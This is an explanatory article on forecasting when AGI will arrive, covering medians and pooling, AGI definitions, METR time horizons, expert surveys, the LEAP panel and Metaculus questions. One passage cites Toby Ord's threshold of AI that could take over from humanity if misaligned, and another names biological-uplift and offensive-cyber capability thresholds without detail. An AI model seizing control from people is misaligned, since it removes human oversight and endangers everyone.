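# Median forecasts for the arrival of AGI and the order of narrower capability milestones

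## What a median forecast says and what is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish estimates of when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had shifted within five years from mid-century towards the near term. Forecasters also estimate dates for narrower abilities that could arrive before AGI, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

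Most forecasts reach the public as a single year, usually the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two people can share a median and still disagree about almost everything else, because the median is one point in a much larger set of beliefs.

### One forecaster's spread of probability

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive can divide 100% probability among the possible dates, including "never". Here is a hypothetical forecast made at the start of 2027.

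| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 12% | 66% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 80% |
| 2046–2100 | 15% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – |

This forecaster's single most likely year for AGI, the mode, is 2028, but the forecaster puts the probability that AGI will exist by the end of that year at only a little over 25%. The median is 2031, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mode is earlier than the median because the probability for each year rises quickly to a peak and then declines over decades, so most of the probability falls after the peak. The interquartile range, from the 25% date to the 75% date, is 2028 to 2042, which extends three years before the median and eleven years after it.

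The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability, and here it runs into trouble: "never" has no date to average. Koby Lewis makes the point in *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (2026): any probability at all on "never", whether from an earlier catastrophe or an enforced ban, leaves the mean infinite or undefined. A forecaster can rescue it by counting only the cases in which AGI does arrive. If the chances lie evenly within each period of the table, this conditional mean is 2038. But suppose the forecaster spreads the last 15% over the years to 3000 instead of 2100. The conditional mean jumps to 2109 and the median stays at 2031. This is a good reason to prefer medians, since nobody knows much about the far tail. (A median can fail too. Someone who gives "never" more than half the probability has no 50% date to report.)

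Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, its 10% date was 2027, and its 90% date was beyond 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, but this version still illustrates the shape. Ord also divides its probability by US presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would cover about a third of the probability.

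Ord objects to single-year forecasts because people hear "four years" as "between three and five" and feel entitled to call the forecast wrong once the year has passed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, recommends giving two points instead, such as the 20% date and the 80% date, which gives the reader some idea of the forecast's spread.

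### Combining many forecasters

Surveys and forecasting platforms must also combine many people's spreads of possible dates into one headline date, and they can do so in more than one way.

The same forecasts can give different summary dates depending on how they are combined. Suppose three forecasters have median dates for AGI of 2029, 2035 and 2060, and give it a 90%, 40% and 20% chance, respectively, of arriving by the end of 2032. The median of their medians is 2035, and the mean is 2041. Averaging their probabilities gives exactly 50% by the end of 2032, so the median of the pooled forecast is 2032.

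The pool's median can also be later than the median of the medians. Suppose the earliest forecaster keeps the 2029 median but is less sure afterwards, reaching only 65% by 2035, while the others are at 50% and 25%. The pool is then at 47% in 2035, so its median falls after 2035, while the median of the medians is still 2035. The median of the medians ignores how confident each person is. Pooling keeps that information but lets an overconfident participant skew the result. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to use a pool of this kind, built from three 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their spreads overlapped a good deal.

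The mean can be misleading across people's forecasts as well as within one person's. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level machines, and let them choose any year up to 5000, or "never". In one group the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092. A few very late answers can raise the mean that much, and no very early answers can offset them because nobody can name a year in the past.

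For one forecaster, the interquartile range measures that person's uncertainty, but for a survey it is often the span of the middle half of respondents' answers, which measures how much they disagree. Respondents could all give medians close to 2035 while each thought 2028 and 2060 quite possible.

### What the date is a date for

None of this arithmetic helps if the event is unclear, and AGI has a whole family of definitions. Four of them recur in forecasts.

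- Most economically valuable work. OpenAI's charter uses this wording, and Sarma and colleagues adopt something close to it. It leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most".
- Every task. In the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Every occupation. The same surveys ask separately about the full automation of labour, and respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later than HLMI.
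- All non-physical work. The three forecasts that Ord would pool concern AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which requires no robots.

Forecasts that use the same label may still be about different things. Müller and Bostrom also used the term "HLMI", but they meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than beating human workers at everything.

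A forecast also depends on what has to happen to a capability once it exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for electrification is a weak guide to the lag for AI.

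Ord's threshold is AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that doubles the pace of technological progress. A commenter on his essay wanted something crisper, because people could argue for years over whether that threshold had been crossed. Ord replied that with a crisp test such as "99% of remote jobs", the date depends on the last few jobs, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with when the dangerous part begins. I think the commenter is right about tournaments, which need a question that a judge can settle, and Ord is right about planning, which needs the date that matters for the plan.

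### Narrower milestones

Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore tie extra safeguards to specific abilities. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers such safeguards, or at least concern.

The two biological thresholds, novice uplift and expert uplift, need separate forecasts. AI crosses the novice-uplift threshold when it can substantially help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It crosses the expert-uplift threshold when it can substantially help specialists develop a novel threat. Novice uplift mainly increases the number of people who could do harm, while expert uplift raises the worst harm that anyone could do.

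Offensive cyber ability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It ranges from speeding up a skilled attacker to carrying out an entire attack without one, so forecasters have to specify which level of ability they are predicting.

Automating AI research differs from the other milestones because it could bring all the later ones forward. It also comes in degrees. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026, which is met when overall progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Full automation is a much higher threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher as milestones on the way to AI that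 beats top experts at virtually everything.

### Time horizons and doubling arithmetic

Many recent forecasts start from a measured trend, most often the trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of the AI's chance of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

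The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works alone. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

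Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the doubling continues at a constant rate, the wait for any longer horizon follows directly:

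time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 6.2 times 27 hours, which is about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take nine and a half months from November 2026, ending in September 2027. At the older rate of seven months each, they would take until the middle of 2028.

If the true starting horizon is twice as long as estimated, the wait is only one doubling shorter, whereas an error in the doubling time scales the whole wait. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task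 set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, so the finding casts more doubt on the historical trend than on extrapolations from today's level.

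Cotra (2026) describes using the method in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March she was guessing that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though the tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose.

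The target is the hardest input to choose. Horizons can be much shorter for other kinds of work than for software, and METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI, either. Cotra suspects that most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might also complete much longer ones. In the same note, METR accepts a related argument, that AGI would have an infinite horizon and so growth must eventually become faster than any steady doubling. There is little data on how sharply growth would speed up, and in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the guess for that alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

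## Expert surveys of AI authors and the LEAP panel

Forecasting a date for AGI from a trend line requires choosing a target and guessing how growth will change along the way. Surveys leave both to the respondents, who weigh trends, obstacles and hunches however they like. The researchers then combine the answers.

Müller and Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They polled people from a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered. The median dates for machines that can do most human professions were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 50% date was 27 years away, close to the 25 or so years that Müller and Bostrom had warned is typical of AI predictions, whenever people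 make them.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023 and appeared in a journal two years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited it as the most recent large-scale expert survey, though its forecasts reflect what the field thought in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

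The team emailed about 18,500 working addresses, and 15% of recipients replied. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts and worriers, the team described the topic vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. People in industry and highly cited authors were somewhat less likely to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level machines might arrive. A committed minority is therefore unlikely to have driven the result, but a widely quoted date comes mostly from people who had not studied the question at length.

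Grace and colleagues asked when HLMI, machines better and cheaper than human workers at every task, would be feasible. They told respondents to ignore adoption and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

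The two versions produced different answers, even though both ask for points on the same curve. The people who supplied years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The team had assigned the versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording. Perhaps people who see a list that runs to 40 years ahead infer that such a wait is normal. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues gave the versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

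They then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, to each person's three points. They averaged these curves to get a pooled forecast, and its median is the headline date. They entered "never" as 100 million years, which keeps that person's curve close to zero for any date of interest and so lowers the average.

| Event and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
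|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% | late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which found a 50% date of 2060 for a similar event. This fits the small change between 2016 and 2022. Among some 2016 respondents who were surveyed again, the 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance.

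The jump in 2023 was probably real, since even the question wording that produced the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined forecast of 2022. It is less clear what the respondents had changed their minds about. The forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. These tasks were expected sooner to begin with, so their dates had less room to move. Still, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular obstacle.

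Neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, but those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### Why tasks and occupations came out 69 years apart

Some respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labour, which is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2116, 69 years after the median forecast for HLMI.

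The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines and to set aside jobs, such as jury service, in which being human is essential. Yet the dates were more than sixty years apart in all three rounds of the survey.

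Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may forecast adoption despite the instructions.

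In the pooled answers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, which is a contradiction because a machine that does every task better than people would already be better at both jobs. Most respondents saw only one of the two main questions, so few had to reconcile their answers.

A third estimate from the same survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, in 2042, which is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for full automation. The method is crude, because it ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported and because human-level performance in many separate areas might not add up to HLMI.

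Wording can distort some answers far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and dates leave less room for such extreme differences. Still, anyone who quotes 2047 as the date AI researchers expect should be able to explain why they chose it over 2116.

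### The order of narrower tasks

The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. Each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could make an AI do it within a year if it chose to. The dates below are the medians Grace and colleagues reported, counted from 2023.

| Milestone | 50% date |
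|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website; fine-tune a language model without help | by 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | by 2033 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Prove new theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 |
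| HLMI | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 |

AI researchers expect AI to handle routine programming early and original research late, after a robot can wire a house. They expect their own occupation to be automated later still, between the mathematical problem and full automation. They may rate their own work as unusually hard to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last automated, computing and mathematics was the most common category, ahead of science, healthcare, management and the arts.

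AI that can do AI research can bring forward any milestones not yet reached, so it matters how early in this order that ability comes. The respondents gave about even odds that the argument for such feedback is broadly right. According to that argument, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research.

None of the 39 tasks concerned biology, so the survey provides no date to compare with forecasts of biological uplift. Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Their ratings could reflect either the likelihood of that scenario or the harm it would cause.

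### The LEAP panel and its conditional median

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Because it can survey the same people repeatedly, the institute can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

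The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Human performance in 2025 is the baseline, and the system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work, exempts up to one task in ten and does not require the system to be cheaper than people. It is harder to meet in that the system must be on sale, which HLMI did not require.

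Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. To include it, multiply:

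chance by a given year = 0.80 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so their unconditional median falls around 2057. The superforecasters' median must also be later than 2047, but calculating how much later would require their 75% date.

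The figure of 2057 is approximate because it assumes that probability accumulates evenly between 2050 and 2065 and treats the group's medians as one person's forecast. A panelist who gave the group's conditional dates and a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 would have an unconditional median of about 2052. With a 60% chance, the median would be later than 2065. If the panelists who most doubt AGI also give the latest dates, the same person is in the middle on both questions and 2057 is about right. Otherwise, the panel's true median could be several years earlier or later.

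LEAP's later date (2050, against 2047 in the 2023 survey) does not necessarily mean that experts have become more cautious, because the two surveys asked different people about different events. The 2023 survey also pooled whole probability curves, while LEAP reports the median of individual answers. Both dates are 24 years after their surveys, close to the 25 years that Müller and Bostrom warned about. The pattern does not always hold, since the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave waits of 45 and 38 years, but it is a reason to wonder how much of a mid-century date comes from habit rather than evidence.

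LEAP has twice asked its panelists how much AI will affect society by 2040. They spread their probability over a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts now give 35% to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. That second 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so some experts must expect AI to change society as much as agriculture did before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

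### Time horizons: a forecast nearly met in 18 days

Wave 8 also included questions about METR's time horizons, this time at 80% success, which is a stricter standard than the usual 50% and gives shorter horizons. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the wave still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, most of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' year-end median.

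An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months over the rest of the year. This matches METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. The experts' year-end forecast was therefore reasonable if the old trend held, but too low if the recent speed-up continued.

Their longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5, and at seven months each they would be complete by September 2027. To arrive in 2030 instead, each doubling would have to take between 18 and 23 months. Some panelists may have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that METR would have hard enough tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. It is also possible that many of them never did the calculation. (The 27 hours that METR reported in November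 is a 50% horizon on newer tasks, so it does not settle the question.)

### Forecasting events and forecasting other panelists

LEAP has had trouble with questions that refer to the panel itself. In its first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, say each one best matched actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute at first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

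Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A political forecaster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose slow progress will answer "30%" whether they are confident in that estimate or guessing. The question is even more awkward for someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI's abilities and a 49% chance of stagnation. It is unclear whether that person should answer 51%, or 100% because everyone would agree if the explosion came.

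In early December 2025 the institute reworded the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the design, saying that a later vote lets the institute score and reward forecasts when no objective test exists. Critics also thought the "slow" description was too fast, since in it AI already did about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The author replied that panelists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

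The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the main problem because panelists gave a probability for one definite event, a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. They were still forecasting the panel's agreement rather than the arrival of AGI. By 2050 the panel will have different members, if it exists at all, and they may be slow to agree or may have raised their standards. Either would put the panel's agreement later than the first system to meet the definition.

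### The choice of respondents

Other groups give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety, answered a survey about AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median date for a 25% chance was 2030. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical jobs, and one put the difference at one to three years.

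People who think AGI is far off have less reason to make AI safety their career, so a summit of this kind will tend to attract people who expect it soon. Public forecasting exercises probably attract them too. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median participant in the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. The 2023 survey covered a much broader group of authors, but few of them had thought about the question for long. No group of experts is neutral, and the choice of whom to survey can move the median by more than a decade.

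### The case for mid-century

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, doubted that experts are calibrated well enough for their dates to be informative, and was more interested in the reasons behind them. A panelist who expects AGI around 2050 has a better case than the time-horizon forecasts might suggest, and can make it while accepting that AI is improving quickly.

Much of the case comes from the definition. Under LEAP's wording, AI must beat a very good professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it does so. AI could overtake programmers, translators and accountants in the 2020s and still be worse than a good head teacher or diplomat for many years. Progress is easiest to measure, and perhaps to achieve, where someone can easily check the answer. METR itself found that horizons are far shorter for visual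 computer work, which shows how uneven AI's abilities can be. The definition also limits cost, so a system that matches a professional at twenty times the price does not count.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well AI can do real work. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions leak into training data. Even a real gain on a benchmark may not change much outside it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better on the year's questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can therefore predict next year's scores accurately and still think that AGI is decades away, as Ege Erdil has argued.

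War, a chip shortage or a political decision to stop could each delay progress by years. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume no such disruption, but the published wording of LEAP's question doesn't include that instruction. Several formal models also gave late dates, although they are now old. Grace and colleagues list one based on comparisons with biological brains, with a median of 2052, one based on emulating a whole brain, with a median of 2064, and two with medians after 2100.

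These arguments support a long tail of late dates better than they support a median in the 2050s. The broad definition explains why the last few occupations might take a long time, but a 24-year delay also requires that AI that already outperforms most professionals, including AI researchers, does little to speed up work on the rest. Interruptions could happen in any year, but a median after 2050 requires that they, or something else that slows progress, be more likely than not. The panel's forecast of eight-hour horizons already assumed a sharp slowdown from 2026 onwards, but the Mythos result, which came before the survey wave had closed, suggested otherwise.

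## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus is an online platform on which anyone can forecast. Unlike LEAP, which collects its forecasts in waves, Metaculus leaves its questions open for years and recalculates the combined forecast as people add and revise predictions. In 2020 it opened one question about a "weakly general" AI and a harder one about a "general" AI, so it has nearly seven years of forecast dates from a changing group of people. In early December 2026, the median forecast for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, was 15 April 2030.

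### From 1,900 forecasts to one date

On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest curves into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and displays its median and quartiles. The interquartile range therefore reflects both how unsure individual forecasters are and how much they disagree.

Metaculus weights newer forecasts much more heavily than older ones. It ranks them from oldest to newest and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. The harder question has about 1,900 forecasters, so the newest 44 forecasts carry about 40% of the weight, and the newest 200 about 90%. The median can respond to news within weeks, but it mostly reflects the small share of forecasters who forecast most recently.

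Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that haven't been updated, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. These two questions close around the year 2200, so a forecast can stand for 18 years without an update.

### The two checklists

Each question sets several criteria, and a single AI system must meet all of them. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four criteria for weakly general AI. The harder criteria also appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money. In a Turing test, judges talk with a hidden machine and a hidden person and try to tell which is which.

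| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
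| Maths or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model car from instructions |
| Who can do it now | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

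Both questions require a single "unified" system, not four specialised programs joined together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car.

The checklist is complete only when its last item is, so the chance of completing it by a given year can't exceed the chance of completing its hardest item by then. If a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will pass everything except the model car by 2029, and 40% sure about the car, they can give general AI at most a 40% chance by that year. Requiring several items can make the forecast date later even if none is especially hard. If four independent items each have an 84% chance, the chance of completing all four is about 50%.

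Assembling the car requires a robot that can handle small parts, so someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 might still forecast 2033 for this question. The two-hour Turing test can also cause delay, because an AI that knows far more than any person, or answers much faster, has to hide those strengths, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train it to do so. Somebody also has to run the tests and announce the result.

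Forecasters have disagreed about which item of the easier checklist would come last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only item with an opponent. One participant in a separate betting question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. The bettor may have been closer. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four items as done, all but the game. However, Mollick credited the three to GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the question requires one system to do everything.

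### How the medians have moved since 2020

The readings up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones come from dated copies of the Metaculus pages. Brackets show the interquartile range where a reading includes one, and a dash means there is no reading for that date.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
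| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 22 February 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| 30 June 2025 | February 2027 (November 2025 to December 2029) | – |
| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | – |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
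| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Late July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The medians moved most between 2022 and 2023, when the easier question's fell by 17 years and the harder one's by about 26. Forecasts in the surveys of AI authors also fell over that period, by 13 years. The Decoder suggests that progress in language models was the likely cause. The group forecasting the easier question also changed, growing from about 20 people at the start to 747 by 2023. Sarma and colleagues say the Metaculus forecasts fell overall from 50 years to five, even with robotics included, and they trust the direction more than the exact dates.

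After 2023 the harder question's median stopped moving steadily earlier. In February 2025 it was 4 April 2030. By October it had moved three and a half years later, to 2033, but by December 2026 it was back within two weeks of its February 2025 date. Forecasters who expected April 2030 and then saw roughly the progress they expected would have had no reason to change their date. The temporary move to 2033 is harder to explain. Forecasters may have overreacted to disappointing news, or a different set of people may have been forecasting that autumn.

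Small changes in the Metaculus medians are probably noise. Between 13 and 30 October 2025, the median for general AI moved four months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved two months later. Most news relevant to one checklist is relevant to the other, so it is hard to think of a development that would have justified both moves.

Forecasts for the easier question have also moved later. In 2023 the crowd's median was January 2026, but the question was still open in July 2026. Metaculus' 25% date moved from 20 November 2025 in the June 2025 reading to 10 January 2026 in September's and 12 March 2026 in October's. All three dates passed without a system that met the criteria. An event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen, and three misses by successive versions of one forecast are weaker evidence than three independent misses would be. They still suggest that forecasters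 underestimated how long the last item could take.

### What the gap says about order

In late July 2026, the two Metaculus medians were three years and two months apart, down from almost fifteen years in 2022. This gap is not a forecast of how long AI will take to get from one checklist to the other, because the two questions have different forecasters and the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the difference.

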